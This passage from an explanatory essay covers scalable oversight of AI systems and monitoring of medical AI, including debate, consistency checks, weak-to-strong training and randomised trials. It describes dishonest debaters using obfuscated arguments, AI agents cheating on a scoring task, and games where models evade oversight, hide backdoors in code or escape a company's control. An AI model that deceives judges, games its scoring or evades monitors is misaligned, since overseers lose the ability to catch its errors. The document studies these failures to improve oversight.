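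The researchers began with chess because chess programs already play far better than any person. The program Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a blunder for Black, rating Black's chance of winning at 68% before the move and 0% after it.

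When the program searched eight times as many positions before each rating, these failures became only three to seven times rarer. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. Supervisors of a very strong system should therefore search for contradictions deliberately.

Language models contradicted themselves much more often. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100%, but in 10.9% of cases the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then decide again after the suspects' criminal records were changed. In 78 cases, the model denied bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one. Newer models probably do better on the same checks.

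A model that passes one check may still fail others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large errors of the first kind fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large disagreements between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a procedure that adjusts a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. This could improve the forecasts, but it would also remove some of the contradictions that a supervisor could use to detect errors, even if the errors remained.

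Medical rules are also less certain than the rules of chess or probability. Staff may watch a patient with a known illness more closely, so even the seemingly safe rule that adding an illness to a patient's record should never lower the predicted risk of death may be wrong.

The main limitation, which Fluri and colleagues acknowledge, is that a system can pass every check and still be wrong. A system trained on the studies available in 2012 could have rated keyhole and open surgery as equally safe for every patient, however anyone worded the question. The checks would have missed the mistake because the answers were consistent.

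### Specialists who can only rule answers out

An expert can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without knowing which one is right. For example, a cardiologist can rule out heart disease without being able to identify the patient's true illness. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives this example and shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such rejections.

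Suppose each case has K possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and there is a specialist for each answer. For each case, the supervisor picks one specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's answer is right. Among the cases where the specialist says no, let q be the share in which the system had avoided the rejected answer. The estimate is then:

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

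For women with early cervical cancer, the four options might be keyhole surgery, open surgery, radiotherapy and a smaller operation that preserves the womb. If the system avoids the rejected option in 180 of 200 cases, q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 70% (3 × 0.9 − 2). The formula corrects for cases where the system chooses a wrong option but avoids the rejected one by luck. A system that is right in 140 cases and wrong in 60 will avoid the rejected option in all 140 cases it gets right and in about 40 of those it gets wrong, a total of 180.

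This estimate is right on average, but it is noisy. With 200 rejections, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. At this level of accuracy, the method would need nearly four times as many cases to match the precision of ordinary answer keys. It could still be worth using if rejections are easy to get and full answers are not. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to guide an automatic search for better designs of AI agents, and the agents' performance improved.

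The formula assumes that the specialists never reject a right answer, and with four options it triples the effect of any such mistakes. If 2% of the rejected options were right, a perfect system would appear to be only 94% accurate. This is a serious problem for a system that outperforms every specialist, because the specialists' mistakes would count against it in the cases where its judgement was better than theirs.

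In 2012, the hospital would have made the opposite mistake. A specialist in keyhole surgery would probably have confirmed that it was a right choice for the woman, and the hospital would have marked the system correct. The method is better suited to diagnosis, where a specialist can often rule out a disease from test results, than to choosing between operations whose long-term effects are unknown.

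### Debate and the problem of hidden flaws

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The judge may be unable to evaluate a whole surgical plan but able to settle the one point that decides the debate. For example, one system might recommend keyhole surgery and the other might object that the tumour is too large for it. A radiologist can settle that disagreement in a minute by measuring the tumour on a scan. If the opponent can always find and attack a false claim, honesty is the best way to win, so training systems to win debates should make them honest.

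The proposal also had a mathematical basis. If both sides argue perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can reach the right verdict on a very large class of problems called PSPACE. The judge could probably never solve many of these problems alone. But the only experiment at that point was a simple test on images of handwritten digits.

A dishonest debater can defeat this scheme with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one claim about a range is false.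 But finding out which one would require factoring the number, and neither debater can do that if the primes are large enough. The honest debater therefore loses despite knowing that the argument is wrong.

In their solution, one system (the prover) breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other (the estimator) puts a probability on each. The prover then has to pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

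Suppose a surgical plan rests on ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, but no chance that all ten are. The prover can do little except pick a claim at random. It will usually pick a true one, for which the estimator's 90% is only 10 points too low, so the prover earns very little reward. The plan fails the test even though neither system has found the false claim.

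This protection also limits the prover, which can win with a correct argument only if the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, and a 5% chance that each study is wrong means at most a 20% chance that the majority view is wrong. A surgical plan that fails if any of its ten claims is false has a ρ of 10, so the same 5% chance for each claim could mean a 50% chance that the plan fails.

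When the prover can't find a stable argument, the method rejects the conclusion even if it is true. That is a cautious choice for most software, but refusing a correct plan can kill a patient who urgently needs surgery. The proof also assumes that the human judge answers the last, simplest question correctly. (The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier one.)

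### How well real judges do

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. By design, about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. The share of human judges who chose the right one of two statements rose from 41.3% before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to 57.6% afterwards. Talking to a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer did not help.

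This improvement is real, but judges who are right 57.6% of the time on two-way questions do not do much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the figure to 65.3%. AI judges gained less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a debate, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A hospital committee could easily have the same problem.

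*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. In the study, one AI system proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was right. Debate improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a hospital might get most of it by asking a second system for one criticism and having a surgeon check it. But the evidence comes from only five pairings, and from problems whose answers a computer could verify.

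A good criticism doesn't help if the judge can't follow it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) examined 12 logic debates in which the judge, an AI model, chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) made the judge's job easier by having AI systems cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simple points that the judge could check. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

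Debaters can also exploit judges' cognitive biases, even without saying anything false. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that in 196 trials where one debater used a biased argument, judges sided with that debater 62% of the time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debate can verify a true claim and still steer how the judge interprets it. A surgeon deciding for the woman might react differently to "nine in ten patients are well after five years" than to "one in ten relapses or dies".

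Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is especially relevant when the judge knows that the system is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on surgery, law and an invented language, each with two possible answers. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but they scored no better than the other half (73% compared with 74%). Ten people who worked without AI also scored 73%.

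In an earlier experiment by the same team, some participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking to a chatbot. They did better than participants who didn't when the chatbot was wrong, but not significantly better overall. Requiring a system to argue against its own recommendation therefore seems worth trying. In the woman's case, it might have led someone to ask how good the evidence for keyhole surgery was.

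### Non-specialists and weak teachers

To test these methods, researchers need cases where someone knows the right answer. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested an approach called sandwiching, which uses an AI system that knows more than non-specialists but less than specialists. The non-specialists try to get good answers out of the system, and researchers check those answers against the specialists' answers. In a hospital, first-year trainees could use a system to plan operations, and senior surgeons could grade the plans.

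*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported the first such experiment in 2022. People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam-style questions and questions about long texts. They did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it, which seemed to show that non-specialists could supervise a stronger model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to be right. Their less encouraging explanation is that participants may have succeeded simply by answering the questions they knew and trusting the assistant on the rest. That strategy stops working once the system knows everything its supervisors know. The team ran a similar experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided. People with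 a chatbot scored 71%, and the chatbot alone scored 75%.

Weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the human supervisor with a small AI model. The small model labels examples, often wrongly, and researchers train a larger model on those labels. The hope is that the larger model already has the relevant knowledge and that even poor labels will bring it out. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

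gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible student − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on perfect labels, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has recovered 15 of those points, or 0.75 of the gap.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people worked on this problem with small models for a week and recovered 0.23 of the gap. A team of Claude agents then recovered 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production". Anthropic also reports that the agents found unexpected ways to cheat on the scoring.

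The agents improved so quickly because they could check each attempt against known answers. In 2012, nobody could have calculated the gap recovered for advice on cervical cancer, because the right answers were still unknown. The type of error also matters, because a strong student may avoid repeating a teacher's random mistakes, but if every surgeon shares a mistaken belief, their labels will teach the student that belief.

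### How large a gap can oversight cover?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight falls as the overseen system gets stronger. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and scored both with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is:

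P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Here S is the system's rating at evading oversight in a given game, and O is the overseer's rating at detecting that evasion. The researchers also gave each model a general rating, based on how people compare its answers with those of other models. They assumed that skill at a game is flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and then levels off.

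They fitted these lines to the results of many language models in four games, then estimated the overseer's chance of success when the system's general rating was 400 points above the overseer's. In an ordinary contest, a player with that advantage would win about ten times in eleven.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
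| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group conversation | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberate flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping a company's control | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher estimated success rate than the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, so all four rates are poor. The backdoor game is perhaps the closest to reviewing a surgical plan for a hidden mistake, and the overseer in that game would miss about nine in ten flaws.

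These estimates already allow for help from models of intermediate strength. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of three checks succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that more steps helped in some games, while in others a single step was best once the gap between the trusted model and the strongest one was large.

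The exact percentages are not reliable forecasts for a hospital, because the games were simple, the models were those of early 2025, and the researchers had instructed them to deceive. Recchia and colleagues also point out that better judges may have won more debates because they already knew more of the answers. If so, we can learn little from the debate results about questions that no judge can answer. Still, the work measures how well weaker judges keep up, which gives researchers a number they can try to improve.

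### Can debate settle what only outcomes reveal?

The theory of debate mostly assumes that an AI system is better than people because it can do longer calculations. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that its advantage is more likely to come from facts it has learned and people haven't. They reason that even a very capable AI system is still a computer, so it probably can't solve the hardest cases of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. When AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned patterns in the proteins that occur in nature.

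A debater can break a long calculation into steps and let the judge check the disputed one. But the claim that a particular way of cutting tissue during surgery spreads cancer cells can't be proved by reasoning alone, because the evidence for it is what happened to patients.

A debate in 2012 could still have been useful. An opponent of keyhole surgery could have pointed out that surgeons had chosen the patients in nearly all the studies, that many hospitals had followed too few women, and that the instrument used to move the uterus might press on the tumour. A judge with some training in statistics could have checked the first two points and concluded that the evidence was weaker than most surgeons believed. This might have led to more caution or an earlier trial. But neither debater could have shown that keyhole surgery raised the rate of relapse or death fourfold, because the trial that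 measured it was still under way.

If the system had instead found the harm in hundreds of thousands of hospital records, it could have shown the judge its analysis, and debate would have been a good way to look for mistakes in it. But the judge would then have been evaluating outcome data, with all its problems of chance, delay and confounding.

Lechner and colleagues also show that, on some problems, each wrong verdict by the judge causes several errors in a system that learns from debates. When a system is trained on labelled examples instead, a few wrong labels usually cause only about as many extra errors. If many surgeons share a false belief, such as the belief that keyhole surgery was safe, it could therefore do more damage in training than the number of wrong verdicts it produces would suggest.

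AI judges have similar blind spots. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had AI models judge whether solutions to science problems reached the right answer by a shortcut, without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Most of the judges' remaining errors were missed shortcuts on problems too hard for them to solve. Checking each step did not make up for this, because every step of a shortcut can be correct.

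*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method guaranteed to let weaker overseers keep a stronger system's rate of harm below a chosen limit. But the method adjusts its caution after observing whether each action did harm, which could take five years for cancer surgery.

All the methods that avoid waiting for outcomes compare a system's answers with something the judge can already recognise, such as a rule of probability, an option that a specialist can reject or a measurement on a scan. They can therefore help a hospital reject a bad version of the system before it treats anyone. But if a version passes and its advantage depends on something about patients that no person knows, the hospital still needs outcomes to find out whether the version is right.

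## How can the system's own effect be isolated?

Supervisors can tell from outcomes whether a version of the system is right only if they know what would have happened without it. They can't learn this just by watching the system in use, partly because its predictions and decisions change the outcomes they later use to judge it. The most reliable solution is to assign patients to versions at random. Outcomes will still be noisy and delayed, and some patients will get a version that may turn out to be worse.

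### When a correct prediction looks wrong

Suppose a model predicts that each of 1,000 surgical patients has a 20% risk of a serious infection. The model is right, so 200 would get an infection under ordinary care. Clinicians see the prediction and give all 1,000 extra antibiotics, and only 100 get an infection. A supervisor who compared the predictions with the results would find an O/E ratio of 0.5 and wrongly conclude that the model predicts twice as many infections as it should. This is an example of performativity, in which a prediction or decision changes the data later used to judge it.

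There would also be 100 infections if the true risk had been 10% all along and the antibiotics had done nothing. The hospital should keep using the model in the first case, but in the second it is giving 1,000 people useless drugs, and it can't tell from the infection count which case it is in.

Retraining can make the problem worse. A model retrained on these results would predict a 10% risk for such patients. Clinicians might then stop giving the extra antibiotics, and the infection rate would return to 20%. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a system predicts that a patient will die even with surgery, and the surgeons therefore don't operate, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct even if an operation would have saved them.

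### Watching only the untreated patients

One possible fix is to check the predictions only in patients who received no extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can mislead. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a 2% risk of a complication and 1,000 with a 20% risk, and a model predicts both risks correctly. At first clinicians ignore the model and treat nobody, so 220 of the 2,000 patients (11%) have the complication. Once they trust it, they treat 800 of the high-risk patients. That leaves 1,200 untreated patients, of whom 60 (5%) have the complication. Neither the patients nor the model has changed, but a chart of the complication rate among untreated patients could raise a false alarm.

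The researchers' solution is to compare untreated patients who have the same predicted risk. In the example, the rates stay at 2% and 20% however many patients the clinicians treat. The method is valid under either of two assumptions:

- **No hidden selection:** among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics, those whom clinicians treat would have had the same risk without treatment as those they leave untreated.
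- **Constant selection:** clinicians may choose whom to treat using something unrecorded, such as frailty, but the bias this causes doesn't change over time.

Under the second assumption, a hospital can detect changes in risk without knowing the true risk. Suppose clinicians treat the frailest patients, so that untreated patients with a 20% prediction have the complication only 12% of the time. The hospital can't tell whether 20% is correct. But if that rate later rises from 12% to 17%, the hospital can infer that the risk in the whole group has risen by five percentage points.

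Feng and colleagues built a CUSUM chart on this principle. It keeps false alarms near a chosen rate even if clinicians' trust in the model changes, as long as the hospital first collects enough data for a baseline. The assumption of constant selection could fail if clinicians noticed the model getting worse and started relying more on their own judgement. In a simulation where this shift began at the same moment as the decline and partly hid it, statistical power fell by 30%. The researchers consider such exact timing unlikely.

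They also simulated how trust affects the delay before an alarm. Clinicians who over-trusted the model treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the true risk changed most among high-risk patients, over-trust made the delay much longer, because few of those patients remained untreated. When the change was just as large among low-risk patients, trust made little difference. Over-trust is therefore most dangerous when the model's predictions become wrong for patients whom clinicians treat because of those predictions.

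Researchers tested the chart on past records from 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using it to monitor a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The chart signalled in late 2020, and its total had started rising in May. The possible causes they suggest include a change in how anaesthetists gave anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic, and the effects of the virus itself. The signal was a reason to investigate but did not identify the cause.

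The method has two limits that matter for surgery. It assumes that outcomes are known immediately, and it needs untreated patients, of whom there are none if the system operates on everyone referred to it.

### Why accuracy does not measure benefit

Even if a model's predictions stay accurate, using them may not help patients. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, consider a model that alerts clinicians to high-risk patients so that they can intervene. If the intervention reduces every patient's risk by the same proportion, then:

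outcomes prevented = (1 − ρ) × true positives

Here ρ is the risk with the intervention divided by the risk without it, and the true positives are the patients who get an alert and would have had the bad outcome without the intervention. If the intervention halves the risk, a model with 100 true positives prevents 50 bad outcomes and a model with 80 prevents 40.

But patients rarely respond equally to an intervention. Suppose 200 patients will die without help. An intervention would save half of the first 100 but none of the second 100, whose illness is too advanced. One model alerts clinicians to the first group and another to the second. The models have the same sensitivity, because each finds half of the patients who would die, but the first saves about 50 lives and the second saves none. Without data on what happens when clinicians intervene, the number of true positives is only an upper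 limit on how many bad outcomes the alerts could prevent.

A model can also be accurate because clinicians have already noticed the problem. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model ranked them correctly 62% of the time, using predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians had started planning treatment, the figure fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. An updated version scored 82–92%, and this fell only to 80–90% under a similar restriction. The restriction also changes which patients and times are in the test, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much of the model's accuracy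 came from clinicians.

Researchers cannot replace a trial by comparing patients whose clinicians act on alerts with patients whose clinicians don't. Feng and colleagues write that another sepsis warning system, TREWS, reduced hospital deaths, but the study they cite was not randomised. It compared patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours with patients whose clinicians took longer. Although the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, the faster clinicians may also have given better care in other ways.

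### How hospitals and regulators monitor AI now

Most monitoring of medical AI falls well short of these methods, and errors often go unnoticed. Price (2026) explains in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that the main American reporting system collects individual injuries and malfunctions that someone has recognised, rather than measures of overall performance. If a surgical system raised the death rate from 3% to 4%, hospital staff might be unable to attribute any particular death to it, and so would have nothing to report.

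The reports that do arrive are uneven. Price cites a study of reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which found that 98% concerned five devices and most described the error only as a "malfunction". Across all medical devices, almost a third of reports are late, most of them by more than six months. Meanwhile, about 43% of recalls of AI devices happen within a year of clearance.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes that each hospital have a unit to monitor its AI. The unit would chart the data going into a model as well as the outcomes. A sudden change in patients' ages or scanner readings would be visible the same day, though it wouldn't reveal whether anyone had been harmed.

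Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes another check that doesn't need outcomes. Five independent models analyze the same brain scan as the main system, and their agreement indicates how much a radiologist should trust the main system's answer. Like the traffic-light ratings described earlier, this check helps with ordinary errors but is less reliable if the main system is better than the five models.

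In the United States, a developer can get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what will change and how the developer will test it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its final guidance on these plans for AI in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. For other changes, developers usually show that the new version is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Price points out that version C may not be equivalent to version A, even if B is equivalent to A and C is equivalent to B.

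The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that tests before release, which use old data and fixed benchmarks, cannot predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It asked how hospitals and developers detect and respond to declining performance. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes no change in policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice.

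Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the paper's ideas, including shadow deployment, in which a device runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output. This avoids performativity, because the predictions can't change the outcomes. For the same reason, it can't show whether acting on the predictions would help.

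The paper also asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. That would be reasonable only if the monitoring could detect any harm. Regular retesting and reviews of sampled cases might reveal that a system had got worse since its release, but they could miss a system that had been harming patients from the start.

Better data may come from ECRI, a non-profit that works on healthcare safety. It announced on 3 December that the FDA had contracted it to monitor how AI devices perform in practice (ECRI, 2026). Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results, but that recruitment of hospitals will continue until March 2027. In the meantime, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, before buying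 a device, how they will detect its failures and who can switch it off, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

### Letting chance choose the version

To isolate a system's effect, supervisors need a comparison group that differs from the system's patients only by chance. The table lists five ways to get or build on such a group. Drift here means changes over time in patients, staff, equipment or record-keeping.

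| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising each referred patient | Confounding, drift, selection by the system | Noise, delay |
| Keeping a random share on the previous version | The same, for as long as the share continues | More noise than equal groups, delay |
| Rolling out across hospitals in random order | Drift that affects all hospitals alike, and the choice of who goes first | Chance differences between hospitals, delay |
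| Randomising inside a registry | Confounding, drift, much of the loss to follow-up | Noise, delay, outcomes the registry doesn't record |
| Non-inferiority trial with stopping rules | Confounding, drift, some of the exposure to early harm | Harm smaller than the margin, late harm |

Randomisation also solves the problem of performativity. Supervisors no longer need to know what would have happened to a particular patient without the system, because the comparison group shows what happens without it on average. The difference in outcomes between the groups includes the effects of everything clinicians did in response to the system, and a hospital needs to know this combined effect before deciding whether to use it.

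The hospital should randomise patients before the system decides who gets an operation. Suppose 1,000 patients are referred. The old version operates on 800, of whom 40 die, and turns away 200, of whom 20 die. The new version operates on only 600, of whom 18 die, and turns away 400, of whom 52 die. The death rate after surgery falls from 5% to 3%, but total deaths rise from 60 to 70. A trial that randomised only patients whom the system had already accepted would miss that rise.

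Schuler and colleagues suggest switching alerts on for one random group and suppressing them for the other, or randomising which of two models triggers them. A trial in Taiwan, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, used the first approach. An AI system read heart tracings from 15,965 hospital patients and estimated each patient's risk of death. Physicians received warnings about high-risk patients in one group but not in the other. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients had died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without them, a difference of about one death per 140 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

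This is much better evidence of benefit than any accuracy figure, though the interval includes effects close to zero. The evidence also applies only to this system and how these physicians responded to it.

### Keeping some patients on the previous version

A hospital could also keep a random 10% of patients on the previous version after a release. If a new scanner or a flu outbreak changed the results, it would change them in both groups. However, splitting patients unevenly reduces statistical power. Detecting a rise in the death rate from 3% to 4% takes about 10,600 patients in total with two equal groups, but about 26,000 with 10% on the old version. A system that treats 1,000 patients a day would need 26 days instead of 11, plus the time needed for follow-up.

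The arrangement is most useful for detecting late harm, because supervisors can keep comparing the same two groups for years. But it can't detect a fault that both versions share. If both spill tumour cells, their results will be the same, and only a comparison with surgeons or a different technique would reveal the harm.

### Staged rollout

When a system changes how a whole hospital works, randomising individual patients is impractical, but hospitals can adopt the system one after another in random order. Suppose the death rate falls from 4.0% to 3.2% in hospitals that have switched, and from 4.0% to 3.6% in those still waiting. Half of the improvement in the hospitals that switched must have come from something else, such as better anaesthesia, so the estimated effect of the system is a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, not 0.8.

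The random order is important because the best-run hospitals might otherwise volunteer to go first. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, introduced an alert for patients who were getting worse at 19 hospitals in stages, but not in random order. After adjustment, patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days if the alert was running at their hospital. Differences between the hospitals could explain part of this result.

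Randomising hospitals is less efficient than randomising patients, because patients in the same hospital share its staff and equipment. If 1% of the variation in outcomes lies between hospitals, and each treats 500 patients, a trial that gave each hospital one version would need about six times as many patients as one that randomised patients. A staged rollout usually needs fewer than that, because each hospital's results can also be compared with its earlier ones. However, a staged rollout does little about late harm, because if it takes one year and the harm takes three to appear, every hospital will be using the system before anyone notices.

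### Trials inside registries

Registries can make large trials much cheaper, because staff already record each patient's details and outcomes. In the TASTE trial, published in 2013, doctors in Scandinavia and Iceland used a Swedish heart registry to randomise 7,244 heart-attack patients. In one group, doctors sucked out the clot before opening the blocked artery. In the other, they opened the artery as usual. After 30 days, 2.8% of the first group and 3.0% of the second had died. That difference could easily be due to chance, although many doctors had expected removing the clot to save lives.

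A registry trial of surgical software could work the same way, with the registry's computer assigning the version when a surgeon enters the patient. Follow-up could continue for a decade at little extra cost. But the trial would still have the registry's gaps, such as the repeat operations that the UK joint registry probably missed in its early years.

### Non-inferiority margins and stopping rules

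A new version may be cheaper or faster without being safer, so a hospital may only need to know that it isn't much worse. A non-inferiority trial tests this. The new version passes if the confidence interval for the increase in the death rate stays below a set margin. If both versions have a true death rate of 3% and the margin is 0.5 percentage points, the trial needs about 18,300 patients per version for an 80% chance of passing.

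MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, shows how this works for AI. It randomised more than 105,000 women to have their scans read either with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. The main measure was the number of cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, since the screening missed many of these. AI-supported screening would pass if the trial ruled out a rate more than 20% higher than with usual reading. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening passed. Recruitment began in 2021 and *The Lancet* published this result in 2026, so developers had years to release newer systems before it appeared.

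Choosing a margin means judging how much harm is acceptable. A margin of 0.5 percentage points could allow almost 50 extra deaths in every 10,000 operations. If developers compared each version only with the last, ten successive versions could in principle raise the death rate from 3% to nearly 8% even though each one passed. This is another reason to keep a fixed older version for comparison.

Stopping rules let a safety committee look at results during a trial without too many false alarms. The committee sets its limits in advance and makes them strictest at the start, when chance differences are largest. In one common scheme with five looks, the groups must differ by about 4.6 standard errors at the first look, but only about 2.0 at the last. A committee may stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would require for benefit. But it can act only on outcomes that have already occurred,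 and the LACC trial had been enrolling women for nine years when its committee stopped it.

### Is it fair to the control group?

One objection to a randomized trial is that patients in the control group get worse care if the system is better than every surgeon. One reply is that the trial is run because nobody knows whether the new version is better. The doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide had good reasons to expect fewer deaths, but in the randomized trial of those drugs, patients given the placebo were more likely to survive.

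Patients in the comparison group can receive the previous version of the system instead of going without it, so they get the same care that everyone received the month before. Giving everyone the new version would expose all of them to the risk of hidden harm, and the hospital would learn less.

A third reply is that the hospital can shift more patients to whichever version looks better as evidence comes in. This reduces the number who get worse care, but it can bias the results. Suppose two versions are equally safe. In the first month, the hospital uses each on 500 patients, and 4% of each group die. In the second month, patients are healthier and 2% of each group die, but the hospital uses the new version on 900 of the 1,000 patients. Over both months, the death rates are 2.7% for the new version and 3.7% for the old. Comparing patients within each month corrects this, though it reduces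 statistical power.

Shifting patients too quickly to the treatment that seems better can also leave too little evidence. A trial at the University of Michigan, published in 1985, tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. After each result, the researchers raised the chance that the next baby would get the treatment doing better. Eleven babies got ECMO and survived, while the only baby who got conventional treatment died. Many doctors were not persuaded, because only one baby had received conventional treatment. In a later British trial, 30 of 93 babies died in the ECMO group and 54 of 92 died in the conventional care group. If the conventional care group had died at the ECMO group's rate, about 24 more of those babies would have lived.

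These replies fail when the early benefit is clear and only the late effects are in doubt. If a new version has already cut deaths within 30 days from 3% to 1.5%, keeping 1,000 patients on the old one would lead to about 15 extra deaths within a month. The hospital would be accepting those deaths to find out whether more cancers return after five years. Shifting the allocation wouldn't help with this, because the five-year results would arrive after the last patient had joined the trial.

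They also fail for a permanent comparison group once the old version is known to be worse. At 1,000 patients a day, keeping 10% on the old version means 36,500 patients a year. If their death rate were 0.5 percentage points higher, about 180 more would die each year. The hospital should end the comparison at that point, or move those patients to a newer version that it still has reason to doubt, even though it would then lose its fixed reference.

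Doubt about which treatment is better is also harder to use as a justification for a trial when the system outperforms every expert. Ethics committees usually accept a trial when experts disagree about which treatment is better. But surgeons who can't judge a new technique might remain uncertain however good it was, so their uncertainty alone is a weak reason to withhold it from half the patients. A committee would need to rely on the outcomes recorded so far, and a new technique may not have any.

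## Where does the comparison with surgery break down?

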